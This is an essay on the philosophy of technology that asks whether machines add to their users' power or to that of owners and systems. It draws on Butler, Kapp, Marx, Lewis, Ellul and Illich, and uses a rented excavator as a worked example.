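# The Extended Mind and Whether Technological Power Is Still Human Power

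## What it means to ask whose power technology is

People can do far more with machines than without them. Philosophers, sociologists and engineers have argued since the nineteenth century about whom this added ability belongs to. Some hold that it belongs to the people who use the machines, because a tool is in effect another limb or another part of the mind. Others hold that it belongs to whoever owns the machines, or to large technical and economic systems that nobody directs and that people have to adapt to. The dispute spans the philosophy of technology, the philosophy of mind and the theory of political power. "Technology" has a broad meaning in this dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* applies the word to all the fabricated means that people use for practical ends, and to the ways of devising and making them.

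### Capacity, power, agency and control

Writers on power disagree about what the word means. Some define it as something a person has over other people. In Robert Dahl's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) presents alongside rival definitions, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Others define power as the ability to do things at all. Thomas Hobbes called it a person's present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word is related to the Latin for being able. Steven Lukes moved from the first definition towards the second. In 1974 he objected that the second hides the conflict between people, but in 2005 he defined power as a potential that may never be used. *Power to and power over* (2012) defends the view that the two definitions describe aspects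 of a single concept, since even the ability to get something done involves relations with other people.

Neither camp's definition is precise enough for machines, which can add to what happens in the world without adding to what anyone can choose. Capacity here means what a person, group or system can bring about. It is broader than "ability", which philosophers often apply only to actions an agent can perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, speaking French is an ability but understanding it is not. Capacity has no such limit, so even a dam has it. Power is capacity that its holder can direct toward its own ends.

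The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that anything that causes a change can count as an agent in a broad sense. The word "agency" usually refers more narrowly to intentional action, which people typically perform for reasons. Michael Bratman added that self-governing agents take a stand for or against their own motives and can later re-examine and revise that stand. Agency here means acting for aims that one has and can revise, so a river that cuts a valley has enormous capacity but no agency.

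Control, finally, is the ability to correct, redirect or stop a process while doing so still matters. A farmer who burns off stubble uses the fire for his own end, so he has power in the sense just given, but he may have no control if the wind picks up. A safety inspector has control without that kind of power, because she can halt a job that she could never have ordered.

All of these often rise together, and a carpenter who buys a better saw gains on most of them. But more capacity does not necessarily mean more power. Suppose a labourer loses his own spade and is put to work on his employer's machine. He moves more earth than before, but he can no longer dig his own garden on Sunday, because he cannot take the machine home. *Power to and power over* draws a relevant distinction between all the outcomes a person could bring about if certain conditions occurred and the smaller set the person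 can bring about as things are. The article uses the word "power" only for the smaller set.

Control can even fall as capacity rises. A man who hits a gas pipe with a spade feels it and stops, but an excavator may tear the pipe open before anyone can warn the operator. More capacity doesn't necessarily mean more agency either, since a faster pump moves more water than a slow one but has no more aims.

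### Whose "human power"?

The phrase "human power" is itself ambiguous. The claim that technology has increased it may mean that each person can do more, that some people can do more to others, or that humanity as a whole can do more to the rest of nature. Everyone could in principle gain the first kind of power at once, as they would if everyone had a bicycle, but not power over others, because any power A gains over B is power that B becomes subject to.

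Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human*, asks whether technology is a strategy of "the human" in relation to nature or a strategy of some humans over others. His example is the Anthropocene, a name for the present as a geological epoch that the human species shapes. He cites figures for 1990 to 2015 in which the richest tenth of the world's population accounted for 52 per cent of cumulative emissions and the poorest half for 7 per cent. The statement "humanity has changed the climate" is therefore true of humanity as a whole but misleading about how much most people contributed.

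Humans have together become a geological force, as Pieper puts it, with consequences out of their control. On the definitions above, this combined force is a capacity, and it becomes power only to the extent that people can jointly direct it. This is close to Hannah Arendt's view that power is the ability to act in concert.

A harder question is whether one person's gain in ability depends on another's loss. Alf Hornborg, an anthropologist whom Pieper discusses at length, thinks that with modern technology it does. He argues that machines in rich regions run on labour time, land and energy obtained cheaply from poor regions, and that modern technology would not exist without this exchange. The geographer David Harvey takes the milder view that machines do raise productivity, that capitalist firms use them for profit, and that a different economic order could put them to better use. Hornborg's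 claim is much stronger and therefore harder to establish. The studies of trade flows that Pieper cites in its support can show that the exchange is unequal now, but not that it would be impossible to build the same machines on fairer terms.

### A rented excavator

Hiring an excavator illustrates these distinctions. A building firm rents the machine and its operator from a plant-hire company ("plant" is the trade's word for heavy machinery). With the excavator, the operator can do the digging of many labourers. The Construction Plant-hire Association's *Model Conditions for the Hiring of Plant* (2021), a British model contract, sets out terms for this kind of hire. Using these terms, we can ask four questions about the arrangement: who sets the aim, who can correct or stop the work, who can take the machine away, and who can refuse to use it without losing too much.

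The building firm sets the aim, or passes on the aim of the client who ordered the building. The operator works under the hirer's "direction and control", and she may do only the work for which the owner supplied her unless the two firms have agreed otherwise in writing. Philosophers of action have long noticed that one event can fall under several descriptions, only some of which the agent intends. For example, a person who turns on a light may alert a burglar without meaning to. Similarly, the operator's digging is intentional under the description "cutting a trench two metres deep", but under the description "starting a block of luxury flats" it serves somebody else's aim, which she may dislike or know nothing about.

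The operator's hands are on the levers, so in the half-second when the bucket touches a cable, nobody else has any real control over stopping it. The site manager can call a halt a little later. A hire contract doesn't always settle which firm controls how such work is done. The House of Lords decided this question in 1946 in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*. A harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to stevedores, the firm loading the ship, and the driver's negligence injured a worker. Under the hire contract the driver was the stevedores' employee, but they directed only the crane's tasks, not how he drove it. The Lords held that the board, his general employer, remained responsible. Their test was whether the hirer had authority over how the driver did the act, regardless of whether it had used that authority on the day.

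That ruling concerned liability, and someone with the right to give orders may still be unable to stop a bucket in time. But the case does establish that the party a clause names as the driver's employer need not be the one who directs the driving. The 2021 terms contain a similar clause, which treats operators as the "servants or agents" of the hirer.

The building firm can also stop the digging, but it must keep paying for the machine. If something keeps the machine idle for a full week, the firm still owes two thirds of the hire rate, unless the parties have agreed on another figure.

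Only the owner has the right to take the excavator away. If the firm misses a payment and does not correct this, normally within ten working days of a written warning, the owner may end the contract at once, and the firm must then give immediate access for the machine's recovery. While the contract runs, the firm needs the owner's written permission to repair or modify the excavator (even to fix a punctured tyre), lend it to anyone or move it to another site. If records of the hours worked conflict, the data that the machine transmits automatically take precedence over the operator's signed timesheet. The owner's control is also limited, since the terms allow for a government requisitioning the machine.

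The contract settles less about refusal than about the other questions. Before signing, the building firm is free to do without an excavator. But if all its rivals dig by machine, it will lose any bid based on digging with spades, and if it keeps losing bids it will close. After signing, the contract lets either side end an open-ended hire on seven working days' notice, but a firm that breaks off a hire already under way may have to pay the balance. The operator can resign, but whether she can afford to depends on her savings and on what other work there is. The owner can turn down one customer and rent to the next.

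Nobody asked the labourers. They could once have halted the job by laying down their spades together, but they can't now that a machine does their work. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described technology as a way of saving consensus, by which he meant both storing agreement and no longer needing to seek it. Pieper illustrates this with a light switch, which one presses without having to reason with it. The building firm has saved consensus in the same sense, because it now needs the agreement of one operator and one supplier instead of a whole gang. The firm can do more as a result, but the labourers have lost control over the work.

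The firm sets the aim, the operator can stop the bucket, the owner can remove the machine, and the power to refuse depends largely on markets that none of them runs. If the operator instead owned the excavator and dug a pond on her own land for her own pleasure, she would be the answer to all four questions. The engine and bucket would be the same, and the hole might be too. Because the person and machine can do the same things in both cases but who holds the power differs, describing what they can do together doesn't settle whose power it is. This report returns to the four questions wherever they distinguish two positions that otherwise look alike.

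### Tools in persons, persons in systems

The extended mind thesis is that tools outside the body can literally be parts of a person's mind. Research on distributed cognition treats thinking as an activity of a whole system of people and instruments. The thesis of autonomous technology is that technical development follows its own course and people adapt to it.

The extended mind thesis and the claim that technology is autonomous seem to pull in opposite directions. The extended mind thesis counts the tool as part of the person. If a notebook is part of someone's mind, then she herself works out what she works out with it, and whatever it adds to her capacity looks like hers. The claim about autonomous technology instead counts the person as part of the system, so that an excavator's operator is one more component of the building industry, which uses her skill for as long as it is cheaper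 than the alternatives. Distributed cognition also studies the system as a whole, but its aim is to find out how the work gets done, and it implies nothing about whether the people inside have lost their say.

Pieper finds a similar divergence among theories of technology in general, and explains it by what each kind of theorist studies. Those who treat technology as an extension of the human being focus on a user and an artefact. Those who treat it as a fetish, Karl Marx's term for a thing whose apparent powers really come from relations between people, focus on the labour, fuel and trade that the artefact depends on. Clive Lawson, for instance, counts a petrol engine as a true extension because it works by its intrinsic causal powers, whereas a banknote works only by social agreement. Pieper replies that an engine keeps working only while somebody supplies fuel and maintenance, which also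 takes social agreement. This is compatible with Lawson's account of how the engine works physically, but the question of whose power the engine is concerns how people supply the fuel at least as much as how it burns.

The two pulls do not strictly contradict each other, however, because where a mind ends is a separate question from who directs the work. Suppose that the operator has driven excavators for twenty years and feels the bucket much as she feels her own hand. She still digs where the firm tells her to, with a machine that its owner may take back. This intimacy with the machine does not change her contract, nor is the contract evidence against it. The two pulls conflict only if we add a premise, either that people direct whatever is part of them or that people who are part of a system do not direct their own actions. Neither premise is obviously true, since a person cannot always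 control her own leg, which may cramp, and a violinist who is part of an orchestra can still decide to leave.

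## Butler, Kapp and Marx on machines as limbs, successors and property, 1857–1877

Samuel Butler, an Englishman, went to New Zealand in 1859, where he farmed sheep, read Darwin's *Origin of Species* with delight and wrote for the *Press* of Christchurch. In 1863 he argued in the *Press* that people were becoming servants of machinery and that machines would one day rule over mankind. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that this was a mistake, because machines were limbs and so parts of people. Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection, reprints both articles.

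Karl Marx had already given a third answer in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58. In the passage that later editors named *The Fragment on Machines*, he argued that the power of machinery goes to capital, meaning wealth that its owners invest to gain more. The notebooks were not published until 1939, so neither Butler nor Ernst Kapp, the German philosopher whose 1877 book was based on the likeness between tools and organs, could have read them.

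### Machines as successors

In "Darwin Among the Machines", his letter of 13 June 1863, Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines. He took the lever as their common ancestor and compared it with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest steamship in the world. Machines had developed so much faster than plants and animals that he counted them as a new kingdom of nature. Butler said that selection among machines depends on their usefulness to people, who keep and copy the designs that serve them and let the others die out. He thought large clocks might die out, as the dinosaurs had, once everyone carried a watch.

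Butler then asked what creature would succeed mankind as master of the earth, and answered that people were building it. They kept making machines stronger and better able to regulate themselves, and self-regulation would do for machines what intellect had done for people. Eventually people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought people might live rather well this way, because machines would still need them for stoking, repairs and building new machines, and because people generally treat their own livestock kindly.

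Butler saw the change already under way, since every day more men were tending machines like slaves and more were spending their whole working lives improving them. So he called for the destruction of every machine. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he replied that the impossibility showed that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

That last step doesn't follow, because people could not destroy all their wheat and sheep either, and nobody concludes that wheat and sheep rule them. Butler himself wrote that machines depend on people as much as people depend on animals, and yet people rule the animals. If a farmer can depend on sheep and still rule them, then depending on engines doesn't by itself make engines anyone's ruler. The step about selection has a similar gap. Sheep bred for wool suit the farmer better with each generation, so by the same reasoning, machines that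 survive by being useful ought to become better servants.

Butler's argument shows how people can lose control of their machines. If people cannot stop the machines without disaster, they have lost a means of correcting them, even if the machines want nothing. To gain power themselves, the machines would need ends of their own, and Butler gave a steam engine ends only by describing it as an animal.

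### Machines as limbs

After returning to England, Butler sent the *Press* an article, which it printed on 29 July 1865. The title, "Lucubratio Ebria", means roughly "drunken night-thoughts", and he presented the piece as the product of a late glass of whisky. Butler argued that animals got their limbs through millions of years of changes they neither planned nor understood, but that human ancestors learned to add limbs by forethought. He guessed that an ape came to walk upright because it carried a stick, and then found that it could also use the stick to hit and lever things. Its mind grew along with the number of things it could handle. Butler therefore called a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal", an animal with a backbone and machines.

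Butler therefore argued that "a previous correspondent" had been wrong to treat machines as separate creatures, without mentioning that he was that correspondent. He now held that every invention adds a part to the human body. An umbrella is an organ of the man who carries it in the rain, and a man's watch matters more to him than his whiskers. "His memory goes in a pocket-book", Butler wrote, some 130 years before "The Extended Mind" described Otto, an imaginary man who uses a notebook for the same purpose. Butler called a railway train a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once".

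If the engine is a limb, people have no rival to lose to, but it matters who has which limbs, and Butler took up that question directly. Most people are born with two arms and two legs, while added limbs cost money. He concluded that the main varieties of mankind were the rich and the poor, who differed more in bodily organisation than any of the races his contemporaries classified. (Elsewhere in the article he ranked whole peoples by their tools, with the contempt usual in the period.) A rich colonist could add part of a steamship to his body and sail for England whenever he liked, while a poor man could go only as far as his legs would take him. Butler proposed to rate people by their horsepower, the amount of work they had the money to set in motion, and by this measure he considered the Rothschild bankers the most astonishing organisms ever seen.

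Butler was partly joking. He admitted that some of this was open to question, and added that a thousand-horse man was more highly organised than a one-horse man but no better. Still, two of his examples matter more than he suggested. In the first, the five hundred passengers do not own the train. Each has bought the use of it, on the company's line and at the company's hours, and the company can withdraw the service. In the second, Butler wrote that a "really well-developed specimen" of the race comes with a large box on wheels, two horses and a coachman. This counts the coachman, who holds the reins in his own hands, among another man's organs.

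### Both views in *Erewhon*

In the 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that an enlarged version of the 1863 letter came out in a London paper, the *Reasoner*, on 1 July 1865, four weeks before the limb article appeared in Christchurch, so he had not simply changed his mind between the two. *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a hidden country whose people have abolished most of their machinery. In the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", Butler gave each view to a different Erewhonian writer.

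The writer who fears machines gets most of the space and a better case than Butler made in 1863. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, separates its strands. One is that nobody looking at the lifeless early earth could have predicted consciousness, so nobody can now rule it out in machines. But Atmore considers dependence the central strand. The writer argues that people and machines have grown to need each other, much as human bodies and the countless small organisms living off them do. Steam has let the population grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of mouths without adding any food. If people lost every tool and all knowledge of toolmaking, they would die out in six weeks.

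The Erewhonian therefore proposes a different remedy. He accepts that people cannot live entirely without machines, and asks his country to destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years. His compatriots settle on 271 years, after several years of wrangling over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. The civil wars that follow are said to have killed half the population. Since the Erewhonians did stop their machines, their servitude cannot have been complete. In 1863 Butler had written as if people either could destroy their machines or could not. In the novel they can, but doing so causes terrible harm, which grows the longer they wait.

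The same writer considers the objection that machines exist only to serve, since people scrap any machine that doesn't. He replies that competition forces people to keep adopting better machines, because those who don't will fall behind those who do, and so machines "serve that they may rule". The phrase wrongly credits machines with cunning, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Each manufacturer has reason to buy the new engine because the others are buying it, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. This fills the gap in the 1863 letter, because machines selected for their usefulness to each buyer may still be bad for the buyers as a group.

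He also considers an engine driver, who stops the train only where his employers have told him to, though he seems to be in charge because he could stop it at any time. The writer says the driver depends on his employers for food and warmth, just as the engine depends on coal. The comparison is unfair to the driver, who can resign, but it does separate operating the brake from deciding when to brake, as the case of the hired excavator also did. The writer next asks whether the people who direct the driver are any freer, but Butler's narrator omits the answer as too obscure to translate.

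In the novel, the defender of machines gets a few pages and loses the argument. He repeats much of the 1865 article and adds the example of a man digging, where the spade lengthens the man's forearm and his hand becomes a joint. He also worries that machines will make people's powers so equal that the weak survive and the human body wastes away, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that only millionaires have a full set of limbs.

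According to the website Critical Posthumanism, both writers assume that a person is, or at least ought to be, the machine's master. Yet both also hold that machines helped to make people what they are. The anti-machinist even calls the human soul "a machine-made thing". If that is right, machinery has partly shaped even the ends people use it for. This complicates the idea that a person's ends are their own, but perhaps doesn't refute it. Parents and languages shape people's aims too, and people, unlike looms, can still examine and change their aims.

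Butler denied that he was mocking Darwin. In a preface of 1872 he hinted that the chapters parodied the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name. The likeness between machines and species is therefore likely to mislead in places, but the argument from competition doesn't depend on it.

### Kapp's organ projection

Kapp took the likeness between tools and limbs completely seriously. He was a geographer whom the German authorities had prosecuted for sedition in the late 1840s, and he spent years in rural Texas, where he read Hegel. *Operations of Culture* calls his 1877 book, *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology*, "arguably the first philosophy of technology".

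Kapp's central idea, organ projection, is that people make tools by transferring the forms and workings of their own organs to outside material, mostly without noticing. The summary of his *Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* on organism.earth gives the example of an axe, whose handle continues the arm and whose head does the work of the hand with a harder edge. Kapp also compared telegraph cables, which carry signals across a country, to the nerves that carry them through a body. He called this comparison "self-evident", according to Urbanomic's *TH12. Global Vertebral Telegraphy & Neural Neuzeit*. He thought that people also learn about themselves by making tools, since they understand an organ better once they have built something that works like it.

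Kapp thought that people make themselves by making tools. His *Selections from Elements of a Philosophy of Technology* (English translation, 2018) starts from a discussion at the Berlin Philosophical Society in the early 1860s. One speaker remarked that human beings have everywhere had to invent a way of life, with art and science in place of instinct, and so have created themselves. The socialist Ferdinand Lassalle replied that this "absolute self-production" was the most profound point about humankind. On such a view, the human body is not finished before people add tools to it. William Stewart makes a similar point in a review quoted in the blog post *Organ projection*, where he says that for Kapp one cannot cleanly separate the artificial limb from the body.

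The wheel is a problem for Kapp's theory that tools copy the form of organs, because no human joint turns through full circles on an axle. A defender can answer that the wheel does what legs do, even if it looks nothing like them. But that replaces the theory with a weaker claim, that tools do something organs also do, or do it better. The weaker claim holds for almost anything useful, so it explains little about why people invented one device and not another. Organism.earth's *Ernst Kapp* quotes a sentence in which Kapp counted even the instruments scientists use to weigh the smallest particles as organ projections, and it is hard to name the organ that those came from.

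The telegraph raises a different difficulty because thousands of strangers send messages over the same cables, whereas a nervous system belongs to one animal. If the network is a projected organ, it seems to be an organ of a nation or of the whole globe, an idea close to what the geologist Peter Haff much later called the technosphere. Kapp's theory concerns where a tool's form comes from, so it cannot explain who has the use of such an organ. Even an axe's form doesn't show who possesses it, since a stolen axe resembles the thief's arm as closely as the owner's.

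### Marx on the machine as property

Grigenti (2016) notes in *Ernst Kapp* that in 1930 Ernst Cassirer traced a continuity in thinking about technology from Hegel through Marx to Kapp. Marx and Kapp both thought that people put something of themselves into the things they make, and Marx added that those things may then belong to someone else.

Marx accepted the limb view for hand tools. He wrote that a worker makes an instrument into his organ through his own skill and strength, and that how well it works depends on how well he handles it. With machinery, the machine has the skill and strength, and its movement determines the worker's. The worker passes the machine's action on to the raw material, watches over it and guards against interruptions. In a fully automatic system, workers are merely "conscious linkages" between mechanical parts.

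Marx described how skill passes from workers to machines. Employers first divide a craft into small operations and give each worker one of them. Repetition makes each operation more mechanical until a machine can do it. Later, when industry is large enough, new machines come directly from science and invention becomes a business. Either way, the knowledge that runs the process is no longer in the worker's head, and he faces it as an alien power. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces this argument, that knowledge can become hostile to workers once machines have separated it from them, to the utopian socialist William Thompson.

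The machine is also not limited by the number of limbs a worker has. German employers once tried to make spinners work two wheels at once, using both hands and both feet, but found hardly anyone who could spin two threads at the same time. The spinning jenny turned twelve to eighteen spindles from the start. This is also evidence against Kapp, since no human organ corresponds to eighteen spindles.

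In Marx's account, the gain from machinery goes to capital because of how employers use the time it saves. Suppose a worker's day lasts twelve hours, and producing what he and his family live on takes six of them. Better machinery cuts the six to four. The day could now be two hours shorter, but if it stays at twelve, the owner gets eight hours of work beyond the worker's keep instead of six. Marx therefore thought it absurd to say that the worker shares in the benefit because the machine lightens his labour. He argued that capital brings in machinery only to the extent that it lets the worker spend more of his time working for someone else.

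Marx did not blame the machinery itself. He argued that a machine would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. He wrote that the hand tool makes a worker independent, and that machinery makes him dependent only because he comes to it as a wage-worker. He even described machines as organs of humanity at large, calling locomotives and telegraphs "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He expected large industry to need less and less direct labour, and thought this could one day free everybody's time for their own development. He copied out an 1821 pamphlet that measures a nation's wealth by a working day of six hours instead of twelve.

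These are two separate claims, as a mill owned in common by its workers would show. The looms would still set the pace, and each weaver would still be a link in the process during working hours. But the weavers would decide together what to make, how long to work and what to do with the proceeds. Ownership explains who gets the added power, as Marx said. The transfer of skill to the machines explains why a single weaver who leaves has so little to take with her, and common ownership would not change that. Marx treated the two claims as one when he wrote that machinery makes the worker dependent only as capital.

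### The factory hand and the mill owner

The owner of a cotton mill decides what cloth to make and how fast the engine runs. A weaver who minds his power looms can stop one to mend a broken thread, and often has to, but she cannot slow the engine, which drives the whole shed. To stop the mill, she needs the other weavers to walk out with her. The owner can sell the looms when he chooses. A hand weaver with a loom in his own cottage could fall out with one merchant and work for another, but the mill weaver cannot take her loom with her when she leaves. If she refuses the work, she loses her wage, and somebody else will probably take her place, since according to Marx employers bring in machinery only where workers are plentiful.

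The owner therefore holds most of the power, though his rivals limit what he can refuse, as the Erewhonian writer warned. This limit may be why Marx often named "capital" as the ruling power where one would expect him to name the capitalist. It seems more accurate to say that the power belongs to the owner, because only he has aims that he could reconsider.

In 1865 Butler used money and will to decide what counts as a man's limbs, which included everything he could afford to set in motion. By that test, the loom is a limb of the mill owner, even if he has never touched one. The weaver is also the owner's limb, as the coachman was for the gentleman in the carriage, and English speakers already called factory workers "hands". The example of the man with the spade suggests a different test, the skill and touch that guide the tool, by which the loom is the weaver's limb if it is anyone's. The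 two tests agree as long as the digger owns his spade and digs for himself, but they give different answers in the mill. So even if every machine is a human limb, it may not be a limb of the person who works it.

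## The case that technology follows its own course, 1943–1995

The looms in a Victorian cotton mill increased the power of whoever owned them. Several twentieth-century writers thought it had become harder to say whose power a technology increased. Some expected applied science to put a few people in command of everyone else. Others argued that nobody was in command any longer, because technology followed its own course and people, including rich people, adjusted to it. All of them denied that a technology simply gives its users more power, but for quite different reasons, some much stronger than others.

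### Lewis on the conquest of nature

C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, gave the lectures that became *The Abolition of Man* in February 1943. In the third, he described a man dying of tuberculosis who had declared that "Man has Nature whacked". The man accepted that he was one of the casualties on the winning side, but Lewis questioned who was winning.

Lewis took the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive as his examples. He argued that a person who pays for a flight does not gain a power of his own, any more than a man becomes strong by paying somebody to carry him. The people who make, own or license these things can withhold them. They can also be used against ordinary people, since aeroplanes drop bombs and radios broadcast propaganda. Lewis concluded that what people call man's power over nature is a power that some people exercise over others, with nature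 as the instrument. He did not mean that bad people misuse good inventions. Under public ownership, he thought, majorities would hold this power over minorities, and in practice a government would hold it over its people.

Lewis was right about withholding, as Butler's train passengers showed, but his conclusion is too general. Later in 1943 researchers isolated streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. Lewis's point applies until the last injection, because the drug's makers could withhold it from a patient. After that nobody can take the cure back, and the patient's recovery leaves no one else weaker. Withholding also works only if the sellers are few or act together, since a customer refused by one baker in a town of twenty can buy from another.

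Lewis complained that writers on society forget about time. Each generation hands its successors a world they did not choose, and each can resist part of what it inherited. If one generation learned to shape its descendants through breeding and scientific education, everyone born later would be subject to it, even if it left them excellent machines. The last people on earth would have the least power of all, because many planners would have shaped them and they would have few successors to influence. Even in the dominant generation only a minority would do the planning, so the conquest of nature would end in the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

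Part of Lewis's claim is already true of anything that lasts. People who build a city around motorways decide how their grandchildren will travel, and the grandchildren have no say in it. But a generation can also give its successors more choices, for example by teaching them to read. The strong version of Lewis's claim requires that attempts to shape minds succeed, and Lewis himself noted that they had gone badly so far. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but mothers, nurses and children had taken little notice of such plans.

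Lewis asked what would guide the people in charge, whom he called the Conditioners, if it did succeed. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that bound both themselves and their pupils. The Conditioners would know how to produce any conscience they liked, including a sense of duty, so they could not appeal to duty when deciding which conscience to produce. They would have only their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature would then rule the Conditioners, and through them everybody else. On the definitions used here, the Conditioners would have enormous capacity and hardly any power, because they would have no ends of their own.

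This last step depends on the doubtful premise that people who can explain and alter a value can no longer hold it. A doctor may know which hormones help her bond with her baby, and be able to suppress them, and still see good reason not to. Lewis would answer, and it seems rightly, that her reason belongs to the old morality, which she has never really left. But then her knowledge and her drugs have not made her a Conditioner, and would not unless she first gave up that morality.

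### Ellul on technique

Lewis imagined a future in which nobody was really in charge. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964), first published in French in 1954, described the industrial societies of its own day in that way. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, wrote mostly about what he called technique, which covers much more than machines. *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff* (Hanks and Hanks, 2015) quotes his definition of technique as the whole body of methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are as efficient as the stage of development allows. It includes power stations, filing systems, sprinters' training plans and advertising campaigns.

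Ellul thought that modern technique had several characteristics that older crafts lacked. One was that the choice of method became automatic. In his view, once people can measure which of two methods gets the same result with less labour, material, energy or time, they have nothing left to discuss. If a hospital laundry finds a way of loading its machines that washes a tenth more sheets per shift, nobody has to order the change. A manager who kept the old method would have to justify it, and habit would not be an acceptable reason.

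Technique also augments itself. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, explains that each advance makes further ones possible and creates problems that people try to solve with more technique. Hanks and Hanks give the example of power stations, which cause acid rain. Engineers and officials respond with smoke-stack scrubbers and a trade in emission permits.

Techniques are also linked, so people can rarely change one without changing others. Car manufacture brought changes in materials science, precision engineering and logistics. Hanks and Hanks point out that a subway no longer makes sense for people once they have moved into separate houses far from shops and workplaces.

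Ellul concluded from this that technique had become autonomous. He meant that politics, morality and economic need no longer decide its direction, and that its "own internal necessities are determinative". He thought that even elites did not control it. Hanks and Hanks explain that inventors, managers, officials and politicians each understand and control only a small part of the system.

The claim about automatic choice is weaker than it looks, because efficiency is a ratio and someone has to decide what goes into it. A farmer can try to get the most wheat per hour of labour, per hectare or per litre of diesel, and each measure favours a different way of farming. The choice becomes automatic only after someone has chosen the measure. *In and Out of Control*, a paper that also criticises Ellul's use of efficiency, concludes that technical processes may well augment themselves beyond anyone's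 control but need not impose any particular values.

A second weakness is how much the word "technique" covers. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) compared two editions of Webster's dictionary and found that the meaning of "technology" had broadened similarly, from industrial science in the 1909 edition to all the means a people uses to provide itself with material goods in the 1961 edition. If technique includes every rational method, then a pollution law and a well-run boycott are techniques too, and it becomes true by definition that only technique can restrain technique. Ellul dismissed the means people devise to master their technical surroundings as "techniques of the second degree", but this does not show that such means fail, any more than a brake fails to stop a car because it is also a mechanism.

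Hanks and Hanks write that people can rarely, if ever, withdraw a technology once they have introduced it, and compare technical progress to a ratchet. Ellul ended his book with forecasts for the year 2000 that a French weekly had collected from eminent scientists, including routine voyages to the Moon, wholly synthetic food and a ban on natural reproduction. He found them chilling because serious people had made them. Astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, but by 2000 nobody had been back since 1972. A defender of Ellul can reasonably say that the flights were inefficient, but this means that neither the ability to fly there nor the money already spent was enough to keep the flights going once the American government stopped paying.

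Governments and firms also help start new technologies, though Elwell observes that Ellul tends to play down their part. The Allied armies wanted accurate firing tables for their artillery, which led to one of the first electronic computers. The American Department of Defense later built the network that grew into the internet. Much earlier, churches, states, merchants and scholars each took up the printing press for their own purposes. None of these bodies foresaw the results, but they had aims and could have changed them. Ellul often moved from saying that nobody directs technology as a whole to saying that it has a direction of its own, which is a different claim.

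Ellul did not think people should give up. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust to treat him as a doomsayer and finds a message of freedom and hope in his work as a whole. According to Son's encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, he later recommended an ethics of "non-power", which meant choosing not to do everything that technology lets one do. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that it is vanity to pretend anyone can check or guide the technical world. It also leaves open what a person loses by making that choice.

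### Illich and the American driver

Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest turned social critic who worked in Mexico, illustrated that cost with the car in *Energy and Equity* (1973). He calculated that the typical American man gave more than 1,600 hours a year to his car. This included time spent driving, sitting in traffic and looking for parking, as well as time spent working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travelled 7,500 miles, which is about 4.7 miles for each hour. Illich put ordinary walking speed at three to four miles an hour.

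If a car averages *v* miles an hour and costs *c* dollars a mile, and its driver earns *w* dollars an hour, each mile takes 1/*v* hours to drive and *c*/*w* hours of work to pay for. The effective speed is therefore 1 ÷ (1/*v* + *c*/*w*). In a car that averages 30 miles an hour and costs 20 cents a mile, a driver who earns 2 dollars an hour has an effective speed of 7.5 miles an hour, while one who earns 20 dollars an hour has an effective speed of about 23. A faster engine would do little for the poorer driver, because even if his trips took no time at all, his effective speed would be only *w*/*c*, or 10 miles an hour.

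Illich mentioned several things he had left out, such as the hours people spend in hospitals, traffic courts and garages because of cars. Including these would make the result even worse for the car. But he also left out things that would favour the car. He gave no credit for carrying passengers or luggage, for shelter from the rain, or for a better-paid job that the driver could not have reached on foot, and he did not count the walker's costs, such as shoes.

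The total of 1,600 hours seems too high, and Illich gave no breakdown of it. At 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles take 300 hours, and parking and waiting might add another hundred. That leaves 1,200 hours, or thirty forty-hour weeks, of work just to pay for the car. If the true total were half of Illich's, the effective speed would be about 9.4 miles an hour, roughly that of an unhurried cyclist. This is still poor for such an expensive machine, but it is twice Illich's figure.

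Pieper replies to Illich that a yearly average speed doesn't show what a driver can do on a particular day. Someone whose family lives 300 kilometres away can drive there in three hours. The same journey would take forty hours at a steady 4.7 miles an hour. The car therefore adds to what its driver can bring about, even if it saves him no time over the year.

Illich's explanation of why the driver keeps paying for the car is more important than the sum. He wrote that an industry has a radical monopoly when it becomes the dominant way of meeting a need that people used to meet for themselves. If Ford were the only firm selling cars, it would have an ordinary monopoly, and people could still walk to work. Under a radical monopoly, people may have dozens of makes of car to choose from, but their workplaces are now too far away to walk to.

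People first rearrange places and services to suit those who already have a new product. They build roads that leave fields too far away for farmers to walk to, and doctors stop visiting the sick at home because vehicles can bring patients to a hospital. After that, everybody needs a minimum of the product to get by.

Illich's example of shoes is simpler. Many people in Latin America went barefoot or wore sandals from local craftsmen, and could walk wherever they liked. Then schools, employers and public offices in some countries began to turn barefoot people away. Shoes became compulsory because teachers and party officials took bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress. Illich did not think anyone had conspired with the shoe manufacturers.

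Someone who owns and drives a car has most of the powers covered by the four questions about the rented excavator. He decides where to go and can brake when he wants to, and nobody may take the car away once he has paid off the loan. But he has lost the power to live without a car, because doing so would mean losing his job or his access to a doctor.

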